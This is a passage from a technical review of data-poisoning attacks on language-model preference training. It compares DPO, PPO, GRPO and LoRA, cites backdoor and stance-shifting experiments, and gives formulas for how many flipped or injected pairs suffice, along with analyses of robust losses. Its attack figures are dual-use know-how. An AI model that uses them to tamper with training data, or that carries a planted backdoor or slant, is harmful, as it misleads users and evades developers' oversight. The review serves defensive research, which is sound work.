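| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama-2-7b | 3,700 | 3,300 | 29% | 29% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama-2-13b | 3,700 | 3,390 | 25% | 37% |

The method removed between 8% and 30% of the flips. Where it removed the largest share, the attack's effect on Phi-3.5-mini's answers fell by half. On the other dataset, the method removed a smaller share, and the attack kept nearly all of its effect or became stronger. On a third dataset, which had fewer training pairs than the models had features, the method removed no flips.

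These untriggered attacks worked with 3.5% to 5% of the labels flipped, far below the 25% in the harmfulness experiment. One possible reason is that honest labels in HH-RLHF consistently favour harmless answers but favour short ones less consistently. If so, shifting a model towards a position would take fewer flips when the honest labels barely oppose it than when they strongly oppose it, as in the count. Length is also easy for a model to change, and an answer can double in length without taking a different position.

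The theory assumes that the attacker knows the reward model's features and can adjust each label's probability rather than only flip the label, and that the developer's training reaches the exact optimum. The calculated minimum no longer holds when training also changes the features, as it did in the experiments with language models. Kusaka and colleagues derive a lower minimum for that case, but consider it too pessimistic for planning defences because it would require training to settle on one solution, out of many, that suits the attacker.

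A correct calculation for the reward might still not predict what a model writes. In Wu and colleagues' injection experiment, the models learned to rank almost all the tampered pairs as intended, but most of their new answers did not take the intended stance. If flipped labels have as little effect on new answers, 66 flips would balance the labels on rent control but not the model's answers.

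## Do larger datasets and larger models give protection?

The 66 flips that tied the labels on rent control were 0.15% of a dataset with 44,000 pairs. If the developer collected ten times as many pairs, the attacker might need 660 flips, or 66 might still be enough. Two results from 2025 seem to conflict. Nika and colleagues derived a number of injected preference pairs that is enough to steer a model, and that number grows in proportion to the clean data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that 250 documents planted a backdoor in models of every size they tried, although the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Both results can be right, because clean data resists tampering mainly when it trains the model toward the opposite behavior.

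### Injected pairs that meet opposition

Nika and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows the clean dataset and can write a pair with whatever difference in features the attack needs. In their simplest case, which leaves out the penalty for straying from the reference model, this many identical injected pairs are enough to produce the reward model the attacker wants:

$$n = \left\lceil \frac{\lvert w \cdot \nabla L(w)\rvert}{0.278} \right\rceil$$

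Here $w$ denotes the attacker's target weights, and $L$ is the loss summed over the clean pairs, plus a penalty on large weights. The gradient $\nabla L(w)$ is again the clean data's pull away from the target. The constant 0.278 is the strongest pull back toward the target that one injected pair can exert. A pair whose responses barely differ has little effect, and a pair whose responses differ greatly stops pulling once the reward model ranks it as labelled, so the most effective pair has responses that differ moderately.

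In the rent control example, 176 of the 220 honest issue pairs oppose a cap. If the penalty on large weights is negligible, the formula implies that the attacker must inject 420 pairs to give the cap a one-point lead. (The earlier figure of 434 assumed that the attacker could only copy the honest comparison.) With ten times as many honest issue pairs and the same split, the gradient is ten times as large, so the attacker needs about 4,200 pairs.

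The formula gives a number of pairs that is enough for an attack, but a better-designed attack might use fewer, so the formula does not prove that every attack has to grow with the dataset. Nika and colleagues also derived a minimum for DPO, but it subtracts the number of clean pairs and therefore falls as the dataset grows. Once it drops below zero, it places no limit on how small an attack can be.

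The same formula applies to a trigger phrase. Because no clean pair contains the phrase, the clean pairs add nothing to the gradient in its direction. The injected pairs only have to overcome the penalty on large weights, so the number needed stays the same however large the dataset gets. Nika and colleagues did not analyse triggers, but their result for an attacker who starts with an empty dataset has the same form.

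### Backdoors that meet none

Souly and colleagues tested that situation in pre-training. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, on text that included 100, 250 or 500 tampered documents, each containing a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. With 250 documents, models of every size produced gibberish after the trigger and normal text without it. With 100, the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest.

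Larger models might learn faster from each document, which could hide any dilution from the extra clean text. Souly and colleagues therefore also trained their two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text. The amount of clean text still made little difference.

They found the same pattern in supervised fine-tuning, where they taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Raising the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the attack's success rate. But the added examples were ordinary harmless instructions. The examples of the model refusing harmful requests always matched the tampered ones in number, and none of them contained the trigger. The experiment therefore shows that unrelated data does not dilute a backdoor, but it didn't test the effect of adding more opposing data.

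Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the study, limits the finding to simple backdoors that trigger low-stakes behaviour. The experiments also did not include preference training. Fu and colleagues varied the poisoning rate in their preference experiments but kept the dataset the same size, so the share and the number of tampered pairs always rose together.

### True and false claims in competition

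In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) tested the effect of training on true and false statements that directly contradict each other. They continued the pre-training of four Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion weights, on text that stated either the true or a false version of 52 facts. For example, one version of a sentence might name Paris as the capital of France, and another Marseille. When 10% of the statements were false, the models gave the false answer 5% to 9% of the time. This rose to 27% to 33% when half the statements were false, and to over 55% when at least 90% were.

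When the new text was evenly split between true and false statements, the models therefore still gave false answers less than half the time, probably because they had already learned the true ones. A reference model's lean similarly survives a tie in the preference labels. But training length was fixed here too, so raising the share of false statements also raised their number. A question with one correct answer also differs from a contested issue, where the earlier training data has arguments on both sides.

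Adding clean data can even make tampering more effective. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) kept 600 tampered fine-tuning examples fixed and added clean ones, then measured how often the model showed a planted persona in tests that used the name Michael. The rate was highest when the tampered examples were an intermediate share of the data. Longer training does not explain the rise. With the same total number of examples and training steps, 600 tampered examples produced the persona in 77.3% of tests and 100 produced it in 7.7%. Clean examples similar to the tampered ones helped the model learn the persona, but the persona almost never appeared when the clean examples were general instruction data.

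In *Phantom Transfer*, by contrast, mixing in clean data could weaken an attack on the model's sentiment towards an entity if the defender had enough trusted data. A developer can't assume dilution will help without knowing how the new examples relate to the tampered ones.

### Steering a preference between two companies

The pre-training experiments in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* come closer to testing a shift in position, because they used no trigger phrase and measured which of two competitors a model favoured. The researchers wrote short questions and answers that favoured one company over another, such as Boeing over Airbus or Pfizer over Moderna, and mixed them into the training text of models with 65 million to 1.3 billion weights. They checked whether each model gave a higher probability to new statements favouring the chosen company than to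 the same statements with the names swapped.

They set the amount of tampered text as a share of the training data, so larger models, which trained on more text, also received more tampered text. Each model trained on about 40 tokens (words or pieces of words) per weight, so the amounts can be calculated. The table sorts the results for the smallest and largest models by the amount of tampered text.

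| Model | Share of training text | Tampered tokens (approx.) | Shift towards the chosen company (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million weights | 0.001% | 26,000 | 3.0 |
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.001% | 520,000 | 11.2 |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.01% | 5.2 million | 18.7 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.1% | 52 million | 19.0 |

At a tampered share of 0.001%, the larger model shifted almost four times as far as the smaller one. When the two received roughly similar amounts of tampered text, they shifted by similar amounts. The three sizes in between broadly fit this pattern. Even without a trigger, the number of tampered examples seems to matter more than their share, at least when the model has little existing preference to overcome. The clean models here favoured the chosen company 52% to 55% of the time. However, model size and dataset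 size changed together, so the larger models may also have learned more from each example.

The preference was still harder to produce than a backdoor. Souly and colleagues' 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, enough to make a model with 13 billion weights produce gibberish when given a trigger. Training on slightly more text moved the 1.3-billion-weight model's preference only from 52.5% to 63.7%.

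Most of that shift disappeared after supervised fine-tuning on clean data. The largest model kept 2 to 3 points, whatever the original share, and the smallest kept up to 7. Tampered preference pairs enter later in training, so there may be less clean training afterwards to reduce their effect.

In this scenario, the propaganda would come from comments on public web pages. The researchers simulated how such pages are collected and filtered, and estimated that a comment aimed at a randomly chosen page has about a 0.13% chance of reaching the final training data, so an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 comments through. Governments that run news outlets have an easier route. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which collects 118 million state media articles, cites evidence that further pre-training on Chinese state-coordinated media makes models more favourable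 to the Chinese government.

### Are larger models harder to move?

In Fu and colleagues' preference experiments, larger models were not consistently more resistant to tampering. The next table shows the increase in mentions, in percentage points, for the smallest and largest models they tested in each of six families, with 3% of the pairs tampered and a trigger in the prompt.

| Family | Sizes compared (billions of weights) | "Trump" | "Immigration" |
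|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5 | 4 and 14 | 7.3 → 82.9 | 48.1 → 82.3 |
| Qwen-2.5 | 0.5 and 32 | 2.5 → 76.8 | 17.4 → 18.5 |
| OLMo | 1 and 7 | 2.1 → 39.2 | 35.6 → 6.4 |
| Llama-2 | 7 and 13 | 95.9 → 2.1 | 72.4 → 9.5 |
| Gemma-2 | 2 and 9 | 1.8 → 1.7 | 13.9 → 30.5 |
| Yi-1.5 | 6 and 9 | 2.2 → 1.8 | 1.7 → 0.1 |

Even within one family, the effect doesn't rise or fall steadily with model size. Across the six Qwen-2.5 models, from smallest to largest, the increases for "Trump" were 2.5, 41.9, 14.2, 1.7, 83.7 and 76.8 points.

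Their label-flipping attack had a more regular pattern. It used a trigger and 5% of the pairs in UltraFeedback to make answers less helpful. The largest model lost more helpfulness than the smallest in five of the six families, all but OLMo, and in Qwen-2.5 the loss grew with every increase in size. Larger models may have lost more because they were more helpful to begin with.

The most relevant evidence on size and politics comes from supervised training. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) used a form of LoRA to fine-tune 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion weights. Each training set had 5,000 examples, of which 0.5% to 2% (25 to 100) were hostile answers to questions about Joe Biden, written by Claude 3 in the style of a Fox News personality. The rest were passages from books. They then asked 50 new questions about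 Biden, and GPT-4o mini scored the answers from −1 (strongly for him) to 1 (strongly against), giving more weight to specific and persuasive answers.

Larger models generally moved further against Biden. After five passes through the data, the score rose by 0.040 (standard error 0.017) for each unit increase in the logarithm of the number of weights. If the logarithm is natural, a model ten times as large shifted about 0.09 more on this two-point scale. The trend was not statistically significant until the fourth pass. It was no weaker at low poisoning rates and somewhat stronger there in the later passes, though Bowen and colleagues describe that analysis as exploratory.

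Larger versions of Gemma-2, by contrast, shifted less than smaller ones. The smallest version was unusually easy to shift for its size, so the larger ones may not have been especially resistant. Among the commercial models of the time, GPT-4 and GPT-4o scored near the maximum.

The clean examples were book passages that contained no defence of Biden, so none of them opposed the hostile examples. The study suggests that larger models learn an unopposed slant from fewer examples. But larger models may learn just as efficiently from honest examples, and the two effects could then cancel out in a dataset that contains both.

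### What this means for a contested issue

A larger preference dataset should protect a model's position on rent control if it contains more trustworthy pairs about rent control. Adding coding and mathematics pairs doesn't change the count of 66 flips. To protect a model's position on a particular issue, a developer would do better to collect a few hundred trustworthy pairs about it than to double the whole dataset.

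Even adding data that opposes the attacker's position helps only if the attacker's access does not grow with the dataset. If someone has slipped 200 pairs into a public dataset, those pairs are further outnumbered each time others add honest pairs on the issue. But an annotator who labels 2.5% of the pairs will label 2.5% of the new ones too, and a dishonest platform can flip as many pairs as it needs.

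No published experiment appears to have separated these effects for a political position. A direct test would put the same 200 tampered pairs on one issue into two copies of a dataset, then add 2,000 honest pairs on that issue to one copy and 2,000 unrelated pairs to the other. Both copies would have the same number and share of tampered pairs, so any difference between the two models' positions would come from the honest pairs on the issue. Repeating the test on several sizes of model from one family would show whether increasing model size adds more to the effect of the honest pairs or the tampered ones.

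## Is DPO easier to tamper with than PPO?

DPO is probably easier to tamper with than PPO when the goal is to plant a triggered backdoor. In the most direct comparison so far, tampering with 1.5% of the preference pairs was enough to plant one under DPO, while tampering with 5% had almost no effect under PPO. The gap may be much smaller when the goal is to shift a model's position on a contested issue. PPO can only reward the answer the attacker wants once the model has written it. That makes harmful answers hard to reinforce, but most chat models already write answers on both sides of a question like rent control.

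### The same ideal solution

With the same pairs and the same beta, DPO and PPO have the same ideal solution. Suppose two answers, A and B, compete on an issue, and A wins a share $s$ of the pairs. The reward gap that best fits the pairs is $\log(s/(1-s))$, and the ideal model's odds are:

$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)}\left(\frac{s}{1-s}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

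If tampering cuts A's share to 20%, the fraction in brackets is 1/4. With beta at 0.1, the formula multiplies the reference model's odds by $(1/4)^{10}$, or about one in a million. A model that began 3 to 1 in favour of A would almost never choose A. With beta at 1, the odds fall only to a quarter of the original, so the same model would still choose A 43% of the time.

Real models stop far short of the ideal solution when beta is low. Wu and colleagues' DPO models, for example, took the attacker's side in at most 30% of new answers. Any difference between the methods must therefore come from how training approaches the ideal solution and where it stops.

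### What it takes to get through PPO

In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) measured the effect of tampering separately on the reward model and on the finished language model. Their attacker is an annotator who writes harmful prompts ending in a trigger word and marks the more harmful answer as better. To simulate this, they added the trigger word to some prompts in the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF and flipped the labels on those pairs. The table shows how often Llama 2 reward models then scored the safer answer higher when the trigger was present.

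| Tampered pairs | 7 billion weights, random pairs | 7 billion weights, most harmful pairs | 13 billion weights, random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.3% | – | 76.3% |
| 0.5% | 42.5% | 49.1% | 45.1% |
| 1% | 42.3% | 43.7% | 42.0% |
| 3% | 38.2% | 29.0% | 29.5% |
| 5% | 28.2% | 28.1% | 28.7% |
| 10% | 27.2% | 26.9% | 28.4% |

Tampering with 0.5% of the data, or 212 pairs, cut the reward models' accuracy from 75% to 44% when the trigger was present, averaged over the two model sizes. Without the trigger, accuracy stayed between 73% and 77%, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the attack. The 44% is closer to the 50% expected from random choice than to the roughly 25% that a reward model would score if it reversed all its judgements. The tampered models came near 25% only when more of the data was tampered with.

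Rando and Tramèr then used the smaller reward models to train language models with one pass of PPO, and scored the answers to 224 test prompts with a clean reward model. For both sizes of language model, the answers turned harmful only when the attacker had tampered with at least 5% of the pairs. With a second pass of PPO, 3% was enough, though the effect was weaker than at 5%. An attack confined to prompts about murder also worked at 3% but had limited effect on other harmful topics. An attack on one political issue would be similarly narrow.

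Choosing the most harmful examples did not reliably make the tampering more effective. At 0.5%, it affected the reward model less than random choice did. It had more effect at 3%, but random choice had just as much effect with the larger reward model, so chance may explain the difference.

The attack also relied on PPO reusing the prompts from the reward model's training data. With fresh prompts, the trigger would never appear during PPO, so the reward model's reversed judgements would never affect the training. Similarly, an attack meant to shift a model's position on an issue needs some of the PPO prompts to concern that issue.

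### Why PPO can weaken tampering or strengthen it

A simplified case with only two possible answers shows where the methods differ. For either answer, let $p$ be the probability that the model gives it and $z$ the logarithm of its odds, which starts at $z_{\mathrm{ref}}$. Let $s$ be the answer's share of wins in the data and $\Delta = \log(s/(1-s))$ its lead in reward. If training simply follows the slope of each method's objective, the push on $z$ is:

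$$\text{PPO: } p(1-p)\big[\Delta - \beta(z - z_{\mathrm{ref}})\big] \qquad\qquad \text{DPO: } \beta\big[s - \sigma\big(\beta(z - z_{\mathrm{ref}})\big)\big]$$

Both expressions are zero at the ideal solution, $z = z_{\mathrm{ref}} + \Delta/\beta$. But PPO's push contains the factor $p(1-p)$, because PPO trains only on answers the model generates. If the model gives the attacker's answer one time in four, this factor is 0.19. If it does so one time in a thousand, the factor is 0.001, and the push is nearly 190 times weaker. DPO's push has no such factor, because the preference pairs already contain the attacker's answer. Real PPO also rescales the scores and limits the size of each step, so the true ratio would differ.

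PPO has the least effect on answers a model rarely gives, which helps protect a safety-trained model from an attacker who wants harmful answers. It offers little of this protection against an attacker who wants more support for a rent cap, because the model may already express that support in about one in four answers.

The same factor can make the effect of tampering compound. When the probability of the attacker's answer rises from one in a thousand to one in a hundred, PPO's push toward it becomes about ten times stronger. This may be why a second pass let Rando and Tramèr's attack succeed at 3%. Baumgärtner and colleagues saw similar growth over repeated rounds of Best-of-N training.

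PPO may also spread a tampered preference more widely than DPO. DPO trains only on the texts in the pairs, whereas PPO trains on new answers scored by the reward model. Rando and Tramèr found that PPO produced a backdoor that worked on new topics, but supervised fine-tuning on the same tampered data did not. They did not run DPO, and nobody appears to have tested whether PPO spreads a political position to new topics.

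### Where "0.5% for DPO, 4% for PPO" comes from

A common claim is that an attacker needs to tamper with 0.5% of the preference pairs for DPO but 4% for PPO. It comes from Pathmanathan and colleagues, who compared their own DPO result with Rando and Tramèr's PPO result. Both experiments used a trigger and the same part of HH-RLHF, but they differed in other ways.

| | DPO experiment | PPO experiment |
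|---|---|---|
| How the attacker chose the pairs | By the scores of a model trained on clean data | Mostly at random |
| Passes through the data | Up to five | Usually one |
| Beta | 0.1 in most tests | Tuned to avoid useless text |
| Measure of harm | GPT-4's ratings and a clean reward model | A clean reward model |

The 4% figure does not quite match Rando and Tramèr's results either, since they needed 5% with one pass and 3% with two.

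With random pairs and less training, DPO does not look much easier to attack than PPO. Pathmanathan and colleagues used a clean reward model to score how much more harmful Llama 2's answers were when the trigger was present. After two passes of DPO on randomly chosen pairs, the difference was −0.20 at a poisoning rate of 0.5%, 0.41 at 4% and 2.12 at 5%. The effect became clear at about the same poisoning rate as in Rando and Tramèr's experiment. But Pathmanathan and colleagues trained with LoRA, which may have limited how much their models could change.

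Choosing the pairs well seems to matter more under DPO than under PPO. With 4% of the pairs poisoned, choosing them well raised DPO's score after two passes from 0.41 to 5.42. Pathmanathan and colleagues suspect that PPO's two stages protect it from such efficient attacks. Much of the gap between 0.5% and 4% may therefore come from the attacker knowing which pairs to pick and the developer training for longer.

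### The two methods on the same data

In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), Sanderson, Wang and colleagues ran DPO and PPO on the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF. They flipped the labels of randomly chosen pairs, added a trigger phrase to the prompts, and counted how often the finished model complied with harmful requests containing the phrase. Under DPO, a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion weights complied 92.8% of the time when 1.5% of the pairs were tampered with, and every time at 2%. Under PPO, compliance stayed near zero even at 5%.

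The paper is inconsistent about which model produced the PPO figure. The caption names the same small Qwen3 model, but the text describes that model as entirely resistant to a combined attack that succeeds in the same set of results. But a separate test on Llama-3 8B supports the conclusion that DPO is easier to tamper with. At 1% tampering, the DPO trigger lowered a clean reward model's average score from 1.14 to −5.23, meaning much more harmful answers. The PPO trigger had almost no effect even at 3% tampering. Each method has its own training settings, so differences in beta or training length could explain part of the gap.

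Sanderson and colleagues also tampered with the data for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which removed much of PPO's protection. They changed 90 of the 4,500 examples (2%) that taught the model to refuse harmful requests. The resulting backdoor disappeared after PPO or DPO on clean preference data, but it survived PPO in the larger models when the researchers also tampered with 5% of the preference pairs. This fits the explanation that PPO can reinforce the attacker's answer only after the model produces it. It may also help explain why Rando and Tramèr's attack worked at 5%, since their SFT data included the tampered examples. However, they report that the attack also works without those examples in the SFT data.

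Under DPO, tampering with the SFT data helped but was not necessary. Changing 0.5% of the refusal examples and 1% of the preference pairs produced compliance every time, compared with 92.8% of the time when 1.5% of the pairs alone were changed. The combined attack also changed less data, even though its percentages add up to 1.5%, because the refusal dataset is much smaller. It used about 210 fewer tampered pairs and added only about 22 tampered refusal examples.

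Some developers use DPO and then PPO. In this sequence, a clean DPO stage largely removed the backdoor planted through the SFT data, and tampering with the reward model did not bring it back. A backdoor planted during DPO lasted through PPO when the reward model's data was also tampered with. A clean PPO stage might have removed it.

On a contested issue, an ordinary chat model already gives the answer the attacker wants some of the time, which is what the SFT attack was meant to achieve. PPO's advantage in these experiments is therefore weak evidence that it would protect a model's position on such an issue.

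### A theoretical argument that favours DPO

Nika and colleagues reached a different conclusion by comparing the number of injected pairs that the best possible attack needs. For single-turn answers, their result is:

$$\frac{n_{\mathrm{DPO}}}{n_{\mathrm{RLHF}}} \;\geq\; \frac{\lambda\,(d - \sqrt{\epsilon})^2/0.278 \;-\; N}{\big(\lambda\lVert\omega\rVert^2 + 2N\lVert\omega\rVert\big)/0.278}$$

Here $n_{\mathrm{DPO}}$ and $n_{\mathrm{RLHF}}$ are the numbers of injected pairs, $N$ is the number of clean pairs, and $d$ is the distance between the weights of the attacker's target and those of the reference model. The attacker will accept missing the target by up to $\epsilon$. A reward model with weights $\omega$ would produce the target, and $\lambda$ is the strength of an extra penalty on the weights. The right-hand side grows with $d$, so DPO becomes harder to attack relative to RLHF as the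 target moves away from the reference model.

This result depends on the extra penalty in Nika and colleagues' version of DPO, which pulls the weights towards those of the reference model in addition to the usual effect of beta. Standard DPO has no such term. When $\lambda$ is zero, the right-hand side is negative, so the inequality holds for any attack, however small.

Even with the penalty, the result may not apply to a realistic change in position. If $\lambda$ is 1 and the dataset has 44,000 clean pairs, the right-hand side is positive only when $d$ exceeds about 111. Under the paper's limit on the size of the features, reversing a 3-to-1 preference can take a distance as small as 1.1.

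The theory also assumes that RLHF finds the exact optimum for its reward model. PPO seems to be protected because it has to come across the attacker's answer by chance, which an exact optimiser does not have to do. The theory and the experiments therefore don't contradict each other. DPO could be harder to attack if both methods reached their optimum, but easier to attack in practice because PPO often stops well before that point.

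### Newer reinforcement learning methods

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) has the model write several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. In mathematics and coding, a program can often check the answers, so GRPO training on these tasks needs no preference pairs. Sanderson and colleagues therefore consider GRPO essentially robust to tampering with preference data.

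This protection does not extend to politics, because no program can check whether a city should cap rents. A developer using GRPO on such questions needs a reward model or an AI judge, and tampered pairs can slant a reward model whichever method uses its scores. GRPO also depends on what the model already writes. A group of eight answers includes both sides about 90% of the time if the model supports the cap in one answer out of four, but less than 1% of the time if it does so in one out of a thousand.

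Automatic checking can still miss tampering when outsiders supply the answers. Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025), in *Hail to the Thief*, studied GRPO training that pools answers from many participants. GRPO gives one score to a whole answer, so if a correct solution also contains text that an attacker added, training reinforces both. They tested mathematics and coding tasks. A political aside inside a correct solution might spread in the same way, but they did not test this.

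### Loss functions designed for bad labels

Changing DPO's loss might limit the damage from tampered pairs. Fu and colleagues compared DPO with four alternatives, using a triggered attack on Llama-2-7B that made its answers less helpful or less harmless. IPO trains the model toward a fixed gap between the chosen and rejected responses, rather than one that keeps growing. SimPO uses no reference model, and SLiC-HF stops widening the gap once the chosen response leads by a set margin. Robust DPO (rDPO) corrects for randomly flipped labels.

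| Loss | Drop in helpfulness with the trigger | Drop in harmlessness with the trigger | Average drop | Average change without the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 37.2 | 22.7 | 30.0 | 6.5 |
| IPO | 29.5 | 15.9 | 22.7 | 11.6 |
| rDPO | 37.7 | 19.4 | 28.6 | 4.9 |
| SimPO | 32.9 | 22.2 | 27.6 | 4.3 |
| SLiC-HF | 37.3 | 19.6 | 28.4 | 4.6 |

IPO reduced the attack's effect by about a quarter, and none of the others reduced it by more than 8%. But IPO's scores without the trigger also differed the most from those of a model trained on clean data. Those scores are more relevant to an attack meant to affect everyone, so IPO is not clearly the safest choice for protecting a position.

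The formula for rDPO, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives it, shows why the method does little against deliberate tampering:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{rDPO}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y_w,y_l) - \varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y_l,y_w)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

The method assumes that every label has the same probability $\varepsilon$ of being flipped. When many pairs compare the same two answers, the formula in effect replaces an answer's share of wins, $s$, with $(s-\varepsilon)/(1-2\varepsilon)$.

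In the earlier rent control example, the cap won 20% of the 220 pairs. If 30% of the labels flip at random, its share rises to 38%, and rDPO with $\varepsilon$ set to 0.3 brings it back to 20%. An attacker who flips the same number of labels, 66, but only where the cap lost, raises its share to 50%, and rDPO leaves it there for any $\varepsilon$. The developer would also have no reason to choose 0.3, because only 0.15% of the labels in the whole dataset have changed.

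Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, are more pessimistic and allow up to a share $\rho$ of each label's weight to be wrong. Part of their loss penalises the model for favouring the preferred response by too wide a margin, where the margin is the quantity inside the logistic function in the DPO loss. If all the pairs agree, the ideal margin is $\log((1-\rho)/\rho)$ instead of infinity, or about 1.4 when $\rho$ is 0.2. But with beta at 0.1, a margin of 1.4 still multiplies the reference model's odds of the preferred response over the rejected one by about a million, so the penalty alone doesn't keep the model near the reference.

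On the rent control pairs, with $\rho$ at 0.2, this penalty would mean an attacker needed 94 well-chosen flips, instead of 67, before training began to favour the cap. But the attacker would need only 39, instead of 66, to cancel the honest preference against the cap. Between 39 and 93 flips, the ideal model would keep the reference model's lean. The penalty would therefore suit a developer who trusts the reference model more than the preference data.

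Jian and Yang tested their method on a Llama model with 1 billion weights. They flipped between 10% and 40% of the labels and measured how well the model ranked clean pairs. rDPO did best against random flips. When the flipped pairs were those with the largest margins, Dr. DPO, another robust loss, did well at low flip rates, and TPO did best at higher ones. Jian and Yang prove that the trained model approaches the ideal one as the dataset grows, but their proof does not give a limit on how much damage a given number of flips can do.

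### Removing the most influential pairs

The robust version of DPO that Yang and colleagues proposed in October 2026 does have such a limit. It builds on their earlier formula for how far flipping a label shifts the gradient in a log-linear model. The size of this shift, called the pair's impact, is the same whichever response is labelled as preferred, so the developer can calculate it without knowing which labels are honest.

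Their method, Trim-K, deletes the $K$ pairs with the highest impact, where $K$ is the largest number of flips that the developer expects. A gentler version, Soft-Trim-K, keeps those pairs but gives them less weight. After Trim-K, no attack with up to $K$ flips can move the average gradient further from its clean value than:

$$\frac{K\delta + S_K}{N} + \frac{K\delta}{N-K}$$

Here $N$ is the number of pairs, $\delta$ is the highest impact among the remaining pairs, and $S_K$ is the total impact of the deleted ones. The first term accounts for the harm from deleting honest data, and the second covers flips that survive the deletion. If the attacker makes more than $K$ flips, the guarantee no longer applies. If the developer sets $K$ too high, the method deletes more honest data than necessary.

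In the stress test, the attacker flipped 30% of the labels, choosing exactly the pairs that Trim-K deletes. The divergence from the clean model fell from 0.155 to 0.018 with Trim-K and to 0.064 with Soft-Trim-K. Trim-K helped much less against an attack aimed at a particular target model. A penalty for moving away from the reference weights alone gave a divergence of 0.130, and adding Trim-K lowered it by 9%, to 0.118.

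The guarantee offers little protection for a single issue, because it covers the average gradient over the whole dataset. With $K$ at 66, Trim-K deletes the 66 highest-impact pairs out of 44,000, and few of them are likely to concern rent control. All 66 flipped labels could remain without exceeding the limit, since they make up only 0.15% of the average. Applying Trim-K to the 220 rent control pairs alone might not help. If those pairs have similar impact, the method deletes honest and flipped labels alike, so labels that were evenly split between the two sides stay roughly even.

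## Does training with small adapters make tampering easier?

Whether LoRA's small adapters protect a model from tampering seems to depend on the attack. LoRA often trains less than 1% as many parameters as full fine-tuning, which adjusts every weight, so tampered pairs might have less room to change the model. In the most direct comparison, LoRA was less vulnerable than full fine-tuning to triggered attacks but more vulnerable to randomly flipped labels. An untriggered attempt to shift a position differs from both attacks. Small adapters are enough to move a model's politics, though, when all the data favours one side.

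### Why fewer trainable numbers could matter

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?*, begin with how two training examples affect each other. If their gradients point in similar directions, learning one changes the model's output on the other. If the gradients are at right angles, the model can learn each without disturbing the other. The neural tangent kernel measures this overlap. At the start of training, a single layer contributes the following to it:

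$$\text{Full fine-tuning: } h(x)\cdot h(x') \qquad\qquad \text{LoRA: } \big(A\,h(x)\big)\cdot\big(A\,h(x')\big)$$

Here $h(x)$ is the list of numbers that enters the layer when the model reads text $x$, and $A$ is one of LoRA's two thin matrices. Because $A$ has only as many rows as the adapter's rank, it discards most of the differences between texts. In BERT-large, an older model that the researchers used for their main experiments, most layers receive 1,024 numbers. At rank 8, LoRA keeps 8 of 1,024 directions, and the usual starting values of $A$ cut the contribution of those 8 to about a third.

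A backdoored model must behave normally on ordinary text and differently when the trigger is present. This is easiest to train when the triggered examples can change the weights in a direction that ordinary examples don't use, but LoRA limits changes to a few directions. Random label flips do the most damage when they oppose the changes from unaltered examples along the same direction, which is more likely when there are few directions.

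The proof shows only that LoRA's kernel is smaller, and it assumes an infinitely wide network. The conclusions about the two attacks rest on informal arguments from that result. Liang and colleagues add that the weakness against random flips may not appear when a model is far larger than its task requires. A modern chat model may be that oversized for learning a view on rent control.

### Results on classification tasks

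The experiments used six tasks with two possible answers each, such as whether a film review is positive or whether two questions mean the same thing. The researchers either flipped labels at random or added a trigger to some texts and gave all those texts the same label. They ran each experiment five times, using LoRA at rank 8.

With randomly flipped labels, LoRA was less accurate than full fine-tuning, and the gap grew as the share of flipped labels rose. The gap was small for film reviews and larger for matching questions. With triggers, LoRA did up to 30 points better on both of those tasks and about the same on a grammar task. LoRA's advantage was smaller in four other triggered attacks, ranging from 0.6 to 10.2 points of accuracy.

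Raising the rank made LoRA more resistant to randomly flipped labels but less resistant to triggers, so a developer can't choose a rank that gives the best protection against both attacks. On film reviews, for example, accuracy with flipped labels fell noticeably at ranks below 16. Smaller starting values for $A$ helped against triggers but, contrary to the theory, made little difference to random flips.

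Low-rank LoRA used a learning rate ten times that of full fine-tuning and high-rank LoRA, so some of the differences between the methods could come from the size of the training steps. Using the same rate for every method would not have made the comparison fair either, because LoRA usually needs a higher rate to learn well.

LoRA's advantage against triggers was much smaller in a model that writes text. Liang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on instructions, 2% of which had been tampered with so that a trigger would make the model answer harmful requests. Three kinds of attack succeeded 87% to 93% of the time with full fine-tuning and 85% to 89% with LoRA. These percentages are consistent with a test of 99 prompts. If the test was that size, the gaps were only six, four and two answers and could be due to chance.

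### Which attack does a political shift resemble?

An untriggered attack on a position partly resembles both random flips and backdoors. As with random flips, no special phrase separates the tampered pairs from the honest ones, so the two conflict on the same prompts. As with a backdoor, the tampered pairs all teach the same preference, whereas random flips push in many directions and largely cancel out.

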